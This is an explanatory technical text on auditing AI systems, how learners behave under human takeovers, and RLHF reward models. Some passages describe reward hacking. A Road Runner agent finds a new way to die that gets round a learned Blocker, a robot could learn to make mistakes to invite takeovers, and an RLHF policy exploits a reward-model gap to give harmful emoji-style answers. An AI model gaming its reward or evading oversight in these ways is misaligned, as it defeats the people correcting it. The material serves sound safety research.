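Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, explain when adaptivity stops affecting the distribution of the sample mean. In an experiment like this one, the sample mean becomes normal again if the phase that decides the later allocation is a share of the data that shrinks toward zero as the experiment grows, but not if that phase is a fixed share, such as half.

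A related condition is stability, meaning that the number of draws from each arm approaches a predictable value. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) explains that ordinary confidence intervals then become valid in the limit. UCB1 is stable, but Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the current probability that it is the best, is not always. Han (2026) proves in *Thompson sampling* that when arms tie for best, the number of draws from each stays random however long the algorithm runs. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) restores stability by adding a bonus or extra randomness. But stability only guarantees that the bias disappears eventually, and under UCB1 that takes a very long time.

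### Intervals that hold at every sample size

One repair is to use a confidence interval that is valid for all sample sizes at once, which requires no knowledge of how the auditor chose the checks. If the results for one kind of task are listed in the order the auditor obtained them, each new result is a fair draw, whatever made the auditor ask for it. Earlier results affect only how many results are on the list, so the interval is valid for whatever number the auditor ends up with.

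For pass/fail results, a simple version extends the estimate after $n$ checks by

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n(n+1)/\alpha\big)}{2n}}.$$

This divides the permitted error probability $\alpha$ among all sample sizes, giving size $n$ a share of $1/(n(n+1))$, so that the shares add up to 1. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 100 checks, the margin is 25 percentage points, while an ordinary interval at a failure rate of 50% has a margin of 10.

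*Informational Confidence Bounds for Self-Normalized Averages and Applications* (2013) criticises this approach as too pessimistic and recommends self-normalised bounds. The running total of the errors (each result minus the true rate) is a martingale, meaning that its expected next change is zero given everything that came before. A self-normalised bound scales this total by the actual number of checks instead of the planned number. *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* (2018) proves such bounds for any sampling rule. A well-tuned bound of this kind cuts the margin after 100 checks to about 15 points.

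These bounds assume that the true failure rate stays fixed and that outcomes fall within known limits, as pass/fail results always do. The auditor must also decide whether to check an output before learning anything about it.

The same idea works for tests. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents tests of AI systems that stay valid however the auditor picks the next case and whenever the audit stops. A simplified version resembles a bet. To test the claim that no kind of task fails more than 10% of the time, the auditor starts with one point, multiplies it by 2.8 after each failure and by 0.8 after each pass. If the claim is true, the expected multiplier is at most

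$$0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1,$$

whichever kind of task the auditor checks next. The chance of ever reaching 20 points is then at most 1 in 20. If the auditor finds a kind of task that fails 30% of the time, reaching 20 points typically takes about 20 checks.

### Repairs that depend on the selection rule

If a program picks the checks and records its propensities, the intervals can be narrower. Hadad and colleagues give each round a score for the arm of interest,

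$$\hat\Gamma_t = \hat m_t + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{arm drawn}\}}{e_t}\,(Y_t - \hat m_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the arm's propensity in round $t$, $Y_t$ the outcome and $\hat m_t$ a guess at the mean from earlier data. The score is unbiased even if the guess is bad. Its variance is roughly proportional to $1/e_t$, so it depends on how the allocation happened to go. The final estimate is therefore a weighted average of the scores. In the simplest scheme the weights are proportional to $\sqrt{e_t}$, which makes every round contribute the same amount of variance and brings back the normal curve.

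The propensities must be known and above zero, and they must not shrink too fast. A floor of $t^{-0.7}$ is acceptable, but $1/t$ is not. UCB1 doesn't qualify because it always picks its top-ranked arm, which gives every other arm a propensity of zero. The analyst must also fix the length of the experiment in advance. In simulations by Hadad and colleagues, the resulting intervals had roughly the right coverage even for an arm with only about 50 draws in 100,000 rounds.

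*Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy* (Neel and Roth, 2018) instead changes how the data are gathered. A selection rule is $\epsilon$-differentially private if changing any one result changes the probability of any sequence of choices by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. No single result can then greatly affect how often the rule draws from the arm that produced it. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the bias is at most $(e^\epsilon - 1)\mu$.

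In the two-check example, suppose the auditor makes the second check with probability 52.5% after a failure and 47.5% after a pass. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and the average estimate is 49.4% instead of 37.5%. For larger problems, the usual method is to add noise to the running totals that the rule uses. Neel and Roth show that this can keep the bias small with nearly optimal worst-case regret.

If the rounds are independent, privacy also allows significance tests of any kind to be corrected, but the correction is useful only when $\epsilon$ is very small. With 1,000 rounds, it lowers the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to about 0.023 when $\epsilon = 0.01$, and to below 0.000002 when $\epsilon = 0.1$.

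Another option is to simulate the whole experiment. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) take a candidate value for an arm's mean and rerun the selection rule many times on artificial data with that mean. They reject the value if the real average is unusual among the simulated ones, and the values they don't reject form the confidence interval. The simulation also needs means for the other arms, and because ordinary estimates give the wrong error rate, the method deliberately sets these means too high. It also works for UCB1, because it requires only a known selection rule that never stops drawing from any arm. In their experiments, the intervals were up to 50% narrower than those from existing methods.

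### When a person chooses the checks

A human auditor usually follows hunches and records no propensities, which rules out most of these repairs.

| Method | What the analyst must know | Other main conditions | Can a person choose the checks freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds for every sample size | Limits on the outcomes | Fixed failure rate; no look at the output before choosing it | Yes |
| Adaptive weighting (Hadad and colleagues) | The propensity of every choice | Propensities above zero that shrink slowly; length fixed in advance | No |
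| Private data gathering (Neel and Roth) | The value of $\epsilon$ | Choices react only weakly to any single result | Only if the person sees nothing but noisy totals |
| Simulation (Cho and colleagues) | The complete selection rule | No arm is ever dropped | No |

The exception for private data gathering holds because, under differential privacy, anything that someone computes or decides from private totals is also private, even a hunch. An organisation could therefore have one team grade outputs while another team, which sees only noisy totals, decides where to look next. This would not work for a lone auditor who reads the failures.

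That leaves the bounds that hold at every sample size. They allow the auditor to react to past results in any way, but not to check an output because it looks odd. The checked outputs would then no longer be representative, and no allowance for sample size can correct that selection bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) does let the choice depend on the output, using an automatic quality score to help decide whether to request a human audit. This can work only if every output has some chance of being audited, whatever its score, and the analyst knows that chance.

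Recording propensities after the fact is not easy either. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) relies on the probabilities of the choices that were executed. If a program proposes checks and a supervisor sometimes swaps them for others, logging the program's probabilities would record the wrong propensities.

A more practical solution is to set aside some checks for random selection. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 checks of one kind of task, and a program picks 100 of them at random, with that number fixed in advance. At a failure rate of 50%, those 100 give an ordinary interval of plus or minus 10 points. A well-tuned bound that holds at every sample size, applied to all 1,000 checks, gives plus or minus about 5 points. The interval from the random checks is wider, but it remains valid even if the auditor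 glanced at the other 900 before picking them.

If the aim is to catch errors rather than measure them, a program can also select which outputs a person reviews. Gibbs (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, gives algorithms that use a confidence score to send some of an AI system's decisions to an expert. The algorithms keep the share of errors that go unreviewed below a chosen limit, with no assumptions about how the decisions or scores arise. The guarantee depends on the algorithm making the selection, so it doesn't apply when an expert picks cases by instinct.

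## When a neural network is trained on data with human takeovers

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so engineers replace the table with a function approximator, a formula with adjustable weights that estimates values for all states. A linear approximator adds up weighted features, which are numbers that describe the state and action, and a neural network is a more flexible version. In both, changing a weight to correct one estimate also changes others, so the approximator usually can't fit every state exactly. It fits best in the states with the most data, and human overrides change which states those are.

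Suppose a robot works in a north bay and a south bay. Carrying a box earns 1 in the north bay and 0.2 in the south bay. Sorting earns 0.5 in either, and each task ends after one action, so there are no later rewards to consider. The engineers use a single weight $w$ as the value of carrying in both bays. Q-learning moves $w$ a little towards the reward after each carry, and it settles at the value that minimises

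$$d_N\,(w-1)^2 + d_S\,(w-0.2)^2,$$

where $d_N$ and $d_S$ are the shares of logged carries from the north and south bays. That value is the average reward, $d_N + 0.2\,d_S$.

| Supervision | Carries logged in the north bay | Values in a table (north, south) | Shared weight | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 and 0.2 | 0.60 | Carrying in both bays |
| A supervisor stops 90% of carries in the north bay | 9% | 1 and 0.2 | 0.27 | Sorting in both bays |

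The supervisor may only want to keep the north bay clear for visitors. The log records executed actions, and the robot still carries often enough in both bays for Q-learning with a table to converge to the right values. With the shared weight, however, the overrides reverse the robot's preference in both bays. After the supervisor leaves, the robot sorts and earns 0.5 per task, although carrying everywhere would earn 0.6 on average. Q-learning is safely interruptible with a table, but with this approximator it converges to a target that depends on the supervisor.

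### Estimates that grow without limit

A separate weight for each bay would solve that problem. A worse one arises when the learner bootstraps, which means that it uses its own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. To explain it, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use a two-state example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. In a simple version, state A leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both states have a value of 0. The approximator has one weight $w$ and estimates the values as $w$ for A and $2w$ for B. With $\phi$ as the feature (1 for A, 2 for B), the update is

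$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\phi(s)\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big].$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update in A multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and each update in B multiplies it by 0.96. If the robot's policy spends ten steps in B for every step in A, each round of eleven updates multiplies $w$ by 1.08 × 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.72, so the weight goes to zero, as it should.

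Now suppose a supervisor takes over on nine of the ten steps in B. The learner is evaluating the robot's own policy, so it can't use steps where the supervisor acted differently. Each round then multiplies $w$ by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.04. After 100 rounds, $w$ is 37 times its starting value, and a smaller step size only slows the growth. If the learner stored its estimates in a table instead, both would go to zero under either kind of supervision.

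The Bellman operator still shrinks the largest error here, but fitting $w$ to its output can increase that error again. If $w = 1$, the estimates for A and B are 1 and 2, and one application of the operator changes both to 1.8. The largest error falls from 2 to 1.8, consistent with the theorem. But no value of $w$ gives both states an estimate of 1.8, so the learner has to choose the closest fit, which depends on how much each state counts. If A and B count equally, the best fit is $w = 1.08$, which is further from zero than before. If B counts ten times as much as A, the best fit is $w = 0.92$, which is closer to zero.

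Mathematicians call this fitting step a projection, written $\Pi_d$ for data with state frequencies $d$. The learner is looking for a solution of the projected Bellman equation,

$$V_w = \Pi_d\,\big(T^{\pi} V_w\big),$$

where $T^{\pi}$ is the Bellman operator for a fixed policy $\pi$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that the two steps together are a contraction if the data come from the policy that the learner is evaluating. The errors then have to be measured with the same frequencies $d$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that under any other distribution the projection can increase distances by more than the Bellman operator reduces them. It adds that this is not overfitting, since the estimates grow without bound and bear no relation to the true values.

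Too few weights in the approximator cannot explain every case of divergence, as an example that Baird published in 1995 shows. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) describes it in full. There are seven states and two actions. One action always leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of states 1 to 6 at random. Every reward is zero, and the behaviour policy picks each action half the time. The approximator has 14 independent features for the 14 state-action pairs, so it can represent any table of action values exactly, including the correct one. Q-learning still diverges, even though its data cover every pair.

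This combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data is usually called the deadly triad. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* says the instability arises because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective. Human takeovers can make the data off-policy even if the engineers didn't intend this, because a learner that evaluates its own policy is then trained on data from a different policy.

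Some divergence happens only because the step size is too large. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example with one state, one action and a feature of 10, in which a step size of 0.5 multiplies the weight by −4 at every update. Any step size below 0.2 would prevent this, but reducing the step size doesn't stop the divergence in the example with states A and B.

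For evaluating a fixed policy, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes gradient-corrected versions of the update that provably remain stable with off-policy data and converge to the solution of the projected Bellman equation. This prevents the divergence, but the solution still depends on the data. In the example with two bays, the solution is still the weighted average, so the supervisor would still reverse the robot's preference.

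### How much a bounded set guarantees

Until recently, researchers widely believed that linear Q-learning might diverge however the agent explored. Liu and colleagues credit Meyn (2024) with proving that the weights stay bounded under one particular kind of exploration, and they add a rate. The agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise uses a softmax that adapts to the size of the weights. Once the weights are large, multiplying them all by ten doesn't make the agent any more decisive. With step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, the expected squared length of the weight vector eventually satisfies

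$$\mathbb{E}\,\|w_t\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{B_1}{(t+t_0)^{B_2\alpha}}\,\|w_0\|^2 + B_3.$$

The first term goes to zero, so the effect of the starting weights gradually disappears. The constant $B_3$ doesn't shrink, no matter how much data the agent collects. It depends on the discount factor, the number of states and actions, and the sizes of the rewards and features.

The theorem guarantees only that the weights stay within a bounded set, which is much weaker than convergence to the optimum. The weights could keep changing forever inside that set or settle at a poor solution. If the set permits estimates anywhere between −100 and 100, the estimate for going out could be higher or lower than the estimate for sorting, and the robot's behaviour depends only on which is higher. In Liu and colleagues' bound for table-based Q-learning, by contrast, the error goes to zero.

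The result is consistent with Baird's example, in which the behaviour policy ignores the estimates and picks both actions equally often. The theorem requires a sufficiently small $\epsilon$, so the agent must act on its own estimates nearly all the time. A supervisor who takes over on half of all steps violates that condition. Other proofs for linear Q-learning change the algorithm, restrict the features, or assume a fixed behaviour policy that is already close to optimal. A human supervisor can't guarantee that the behaviour policy is fixed and close to optimal.

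Even when the weights converge, they may reach different solutions in different runs. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) shows ten runs of Q-learning from identical starting weights, nine of which converge to one solution while the tenth approaches another. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) reports that Mehta and Meyn have constructed examples that have several solutions even though the approximator could represent the true values exactly. When Q-learning stores its values in a table, it has only one possible limit, so chance can affect how long it takes to converge but not which solution it reaches.

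### What happens in large networks

Deep Q-networks, which combine Q-learning with a neural network, contain all three parts of the deadly triad, yet they learned to play many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for divergence in 336 variants of the method on 57 games, with three runs of each. The rewards and discount factor kept every true value at or below 100, so the researchers counted any larger estimate as "soft divergence".

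With the plain Q-learning update, estimates went above 100 in 61% of runs. They often grew to more than a million but typically came back down, and no run diverged without limit. The most stable variants bootstrapped from a target network, a copy of the network that the program updates only occasionally. In the example with A and B, a target network slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. Larger networks were less stable, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

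The researchers also varied how often the learner replayed each stored step. The more it favoured steps with large errors, the more often the estimates went above 100. Human takeovers also change the mix of data, so this is indirect evidence that they could affect stability. The experiment had no human supervisor, though, and an estimate below 100 can still be inaccurate.

A small, older experiment by Möhn did interrupt the learner. Sarsa and Q-learning each had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ended whenever the cart went more than one unit to the right. With interruptions, the average position of Q-learning's cart moved from 0.07 to 0.16 units left of centre, and Sarsa's from 0.06 to 0.12. Möhn found the data too unstable for firm conclusions. Ending the episode also made the interruption part of the environment, so Q-learning with a table might well have shifted too.

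### Forgetting what the supervisor prevented

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could keep a neural-network agent from ever making a catastrophic mistake. It defined a catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized the agent. A second network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and permanently took over the job.

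Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. A comparison agent that was penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. It also seemed to learn more slowly and scored much lower, so blocking didn't hold back learning and may have helped.

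To find out why penalties weren't enough, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the supervised Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game:

| Is the network still learning? | How the agent picks actions | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 |
| Yes | Always the most probable action | 0.079 |
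| No | At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.003 |
| No | Always the most probable action | 0 |

Random choices explain only a small part of the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, since most of the attempts stopped when learning stopped. Saunders and colleagues attribute the rest to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it adjusts to new data. A successful agent no longer attempts catastrophes, so they disappear from its data. The weight changes that improve its play then also alter its response to the dangerous situation. In the trained agent, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. A table would have avoided this, because an entry stays the same until the agent tries that action again.

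The person stopped overseeing the agent after a few hours, but the Blocker stayed in place. Based on the actions the agent attempted, it would have caused about one catastrophe in every 80 episodes of Pong without the Blocker, so it had not learned to be safe on its own.

The Blocker could fail as well. In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way, which was to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Spending twenty minutes correcting mislabelled frames and then retraining the Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

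Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human time needed:

$$\text{time} = \text{seconds per frame} \times \text{frames per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. If the agent already avoided most catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 frames or so, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. Good behaviour therefore makes these examples scarce for the supervisor, and it also removes them from the agent's own data.

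### Takeovers that make learning possible

The main argument for human takeovers on physical robots is that they speed up learning. A robot often gets a reward only when it finishes the task, so if it never finishes by chance, it has nothing to learn from. The convergence theorems guarantee only that the robot will eventually succeed if it explores forever.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without help on a real robot arm. Without help, the arm had a 0% success rate at both transferring a ring and folding a towel. With a program that stepped in to help, it reached 88% and 85% in the same training time. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes across all five tasks. No convergence theorem predicts results like these, but they are strong evidence that a learner without help can be too slow to be useful.

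Human corrections also vary in quality. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained robots on eight tasks, including hanging a decorative knot on a hook. People acted consistently when picking up the knot but not when aiming for the small hook. The method therefore keeps the robot close to the person's actions where these are consistent and uses its own value estimates to choose actions elsewhere.

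An episode counted as a success only if the robot completed it without human help. The method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time needed by HIL-SERL, an established way to feed human corrections into off-policy learning. The method took about 15 minutes to reach 90% on the cabinet task, and it reached 100% on the knot task after an hour. HG-DAgger, which only imitates the corrections, did better at first but fell to 40% as more imperfect corrections came in.

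The method deliberately changes the data distribution. Half of each training batch comes from a store of human demonstrations and corrections, and half from everything that happened during training. If a person controls 5% of the robot's steps, human actions still make up about 52% of what the network learns from. A distorted mix of data led to the wrong preference in the two bays, but here it helps, apparently because the extra weight falls on the few steps that lead to success.

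The timing of takeovers mattered too. Zhao and colleagues observed that correcting every small mistake slowed training and made the policy rely on help. They gave their operators these guidelines:

- complete the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes;
- after a serious deviation, let the robot continue until time runs out;
- if it goes wrong twice in the same place, step in earlier the next time;
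- after five failures in a row, demonstrate the whole task again.

This advice resembles the exploration condition, because a robot that never sees where its mistakes lead can't learn their value. The advice comes from experience rather than an experiment comparing different timings.

Good unassisted performance also sometimes dropped when conditions changed. When someone moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, success fell from 100% to 53%. A similar disturbance with a rubbish bin reduced HG-DAgger's success rate from 93% to 7%, while the new method's stayed at 93%. Each figure comes from 15 trials.

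### When people decide to step in

A learner can get more out of each takeover if it knows why the person stepped in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that the probability of a takeover is

$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_r)] - c\big),$$

where $a_h$ is the person's preferred action, $a_r$ is what they expect the robot to do, $c$ is the effort of stepping in, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the person does nothing, the robot's expected action was probably good enough. The learner can therefore use the steps without takeovers as well, which most methods ignore.

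With 15 episodes of training data, the method was best or tied for best on four simulated tasks. The tests used the trained policy alone, without the takeover model. However, the simulated supervisors followed the same formula that the learner assumed, which gave the method an advantage it might not have with real people.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked such assumptions against eight people who supervised simulated robots in 24 training runs. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. People took over when the robot had stopped making progress over a longer period. Their corrections were worse than a well-trained policy's actions, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned.

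If takeovers depend on recent history, a fixed override probability for each state is the wrong model. A table-based Q-learner that sees the full state can tolerate history-dependent takeovers, but a network's estimates are influenced by the pattern of takeovers. Testing with simulated supervisors can also make the wrong algorithm look best. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, and tests with it ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people. Rankings from simulated supervisors that reacted to single bad actions matched the human ranking less well.

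### Avoiding takeovers or seeking them

Some methods penalize the agent for each takeover. In Pronovost and colleagues' lunar lander task, this taught the agent to stay away from the ground. They propose a remedy and prove that it doesn't increase interventions, but the proof assumes that the agent can choose among all possible policies. They acknowledge that with neural networks, the set of available policies may not have the shape the proof requires, so the guarantee applies to an ideal case.

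In their experiments, keeping the agent close to an earlier policy worked better than only training it to avoid interventions, particularly when the supervisor gave little information. It also coped better with delayed interventions. However, the earlier policy has to contain some knowledge of the task. When that policy had learned only from the interventions, the method's success rate stayed at nearly 50%. All the supervisors were simulated, so the study didn't test what happens when a real person leaves.

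Teegavarapu and colleagues do the opposite and give a bonus for the actions people take during a takeover. The bonus encourages the robot to try similar actions without forcing it to copy them. However, the robot could learn to make mistakes so that someone will take over. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary bootstrapping would add 0.45 to the value of the mistake just before the takeover.

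Their solution is to keep two sets of estimates. One includes only task rewards, and the other adds the bonus but uses the task-only estimates for the next state. The bonus then raises the value of the correction but not of the mistake that came before it. In simulation, this version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one set of estimates got worse as the bonus increased. Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network still spreads the bonus to similar situations, so the separation is less complete than it would be in a table. The bonus also fades only if takeovers become rare, so under permanent supervision it would keep influencing what the robot does.

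Four people then supervised simulated robots on two tasks, and the method beat all five alternatives. On three tasks with a real arm, it achieved success rates 10–50% higher than other reinforcement learning methods, with almost 30% less human effort. The difference was larger for two-armed robots that started from a pretrained model. The method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 trials, while the best alternative never did, and it poured coffee beans successfully in seven of ten trials, compared with three. The scores come from separate evaluation episodes with saved policies, not from the training runs in which people helped. Only one person supervised the real arm, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between supervisors.

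### Letting a program decide when to help

Lin and colleagues hand most of the supervision to a program that learns alongside the robot. At each decision point, the program chooses between the robot's learned policy, a controller that steers back to a successful demonstration, and a set of preprogrammed movements for the task. The program receives the task's reward minus a penalty for using help. A person can still take over for safety.

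After training, the average success rate was 90%, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL, based on 60 test episodes per task. If the episodes are independent, the difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 6 percentage points. The reduction in human work is clearer. People controlled 0.8% of the training steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL.

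Automatic help and human takeovers together still accounted for 56% of training steps, so the robot acted on its own in fewer than half of them. Without the preprogrammed movements, success on the ring and towel tasks fell to zero, so engineers had replaced much of the supervisor's work with task knowledge they built in beforehand.

A program that always chooses the most successful option may also stop using the learned policy while it is still bad and never find out that it has improved. Lin and colleagues prevent this by regularly making the program let the learned policy act alone for a period. These periods get longer after repeated good performance and shorter after serious deviations. On the ring task, the learned policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training. Its success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88%, which shows that the policy itself had improved,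 not just the help it received.

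## When the reward is learned from human judgements

A robot arm's reward is easy to check because the arm has either moved the ring or it hasn't. There is no such test for whether a chatbot's answer was helpful, and people can't grade every answer it produces in training. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward is now an estimate too, and its accuracy depends on which answers people judged.

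### The feedback loop

People usually compare answers instead of scoring them, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as often easier and more reliable. The loop has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to each of many prompts $x$.
2. People pick the better answer.
3. Developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ to these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y$ is $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of 1 between two scores means that people prefer the better answer 73% of the time.
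4. Developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

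Theorists usually treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action that ends the episode. There is no next state, so the bootstrapping problems of Q-learning don't arise.

The data depend on the policy at step 1, because people can judge only the answers it writes. The data also depend on which of those answers the developers send to people. Step 4 then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from.

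### Low error, high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a reward model that is accurate on its training data guarantees a good policy. They measure the reward model's average error under the data distribution $D$, as a fraction of the range of the true reward $R$. They scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a given error $\varepsilon$ and regret limit $L$, a distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

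If $D$ gives every state-action pair some probability, a small enough error always suffices. Without a KL penalty, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of } J_R}{\text{range of } R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $J_R$ is the total discounted reward of a policy. The required accuracy therefore depends on the rarest pair in the data, much as the speed of Q-learning depends on the least-visited one.

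For a fixed $\varepsilon$, $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and uses only state-action pairs that together make up less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can give these pairs the top score, be exactly right everywhere else, and still have an average error below $\varepsilon$.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some styles will hardly ever appear in the training data. Suppose a refusal has a true reward of 1 and any harmful answer has a true reward of 0. Before RLHF, the model refuses 90% of the time, gives a harmful answer in ordinary style almost 10% of the time, and gives one in the emoji style once in 10,000 answers. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the emoji style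 a 2.

The reward model's average error is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, which looks very small. But without a KL penalty, the best policy for this reward model always gives the harmful emoji answer and has a regret of 1. By the formula, guaranteeing regret below 0.5 would require an average error below 0.000035. A thousand comparisons are unlikely to reveal the problem, because there is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 answers is in the emoji style.

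A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Refusals | Harmful, ordinary style | Harmful, emoji style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 96% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.07% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 29% | Almost none | 71% |
| 0.05 | Almost none | Almost none | Almost all |

Moderate optimisation makes the chatbot safer, but further optimisation makes it worse than it was at the start. The reward model's scores would not show the turning point, because the average score keeps rising.

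Fluri and colleagues prove that the KL penalty doesn't remove the problem in general. For any fixed penalty, the data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers. Collecting different data may not help, because with 1,000 harmful styles, at least one must make up 0.1% or less of any data distribution.

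These worst-case results show that a bad reward model is compatible with the data, but not how likely training is to produce one. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in English and French may well penalise harmful answers that contain emojis too. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use. They also suggest that the results may explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

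### Coverage

Theorists describe the gap between judged and optimised answers with a coverage ratio. If people judged answers from a distribution $\mu$, let $C$ be the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$. For any error $e$ in the reward model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e^2\Big]\le C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2].$$

In the chatbot example with $\beta=0.1$, the emoji style rises from 0.01% to 71% of answers, a factor of 7,100. The mean squared error grows by the same factor, from 0.0004 to 2.8.

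*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to compare RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared reward error on the judged data, both methods fall short of the best policy by at most an amount on the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For DPO, $C$ must bound the ratio for every possible policy. For RLHF with bounded scores, it must do so only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because the penalty keeps the trained policy within that distance.

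Song and colleagues' counterexample for DPO has three answers, and the reference model never gives the third. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of the other two by 0.01 each. With $\beta=0.1$, their probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to the third answer, which nobody has judged. RLHF avoids this because it samples from the current policy and penalises any answer that the reference model wouldn't give. Song and colleagues add such a penalty to DPO, using newly sampled answers but no new human labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 50%.

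A KL limit gives only partial protection because it restricts an average. The ratio for a single answer can still be exponentially large, as Song and colleagues point out. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ data points, given good coverage of the features that determine the reward. But the proof assumes that the reward is linear in those features, and the paper warns that relying on the bound in safety-critical settings could lead people to underestimate errors.

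### What fresh comparisons change

Once the chatbot gives emoji answers 71% of the time, people can hardly miss them. A new batch of 1,000 comparisons would contain about 1,400 emoji answers, whereas the original batch contained 0.2 on average. If somebody collects new data after the chatbot has been optimised against a flawed reward model, that data will show the flaw.

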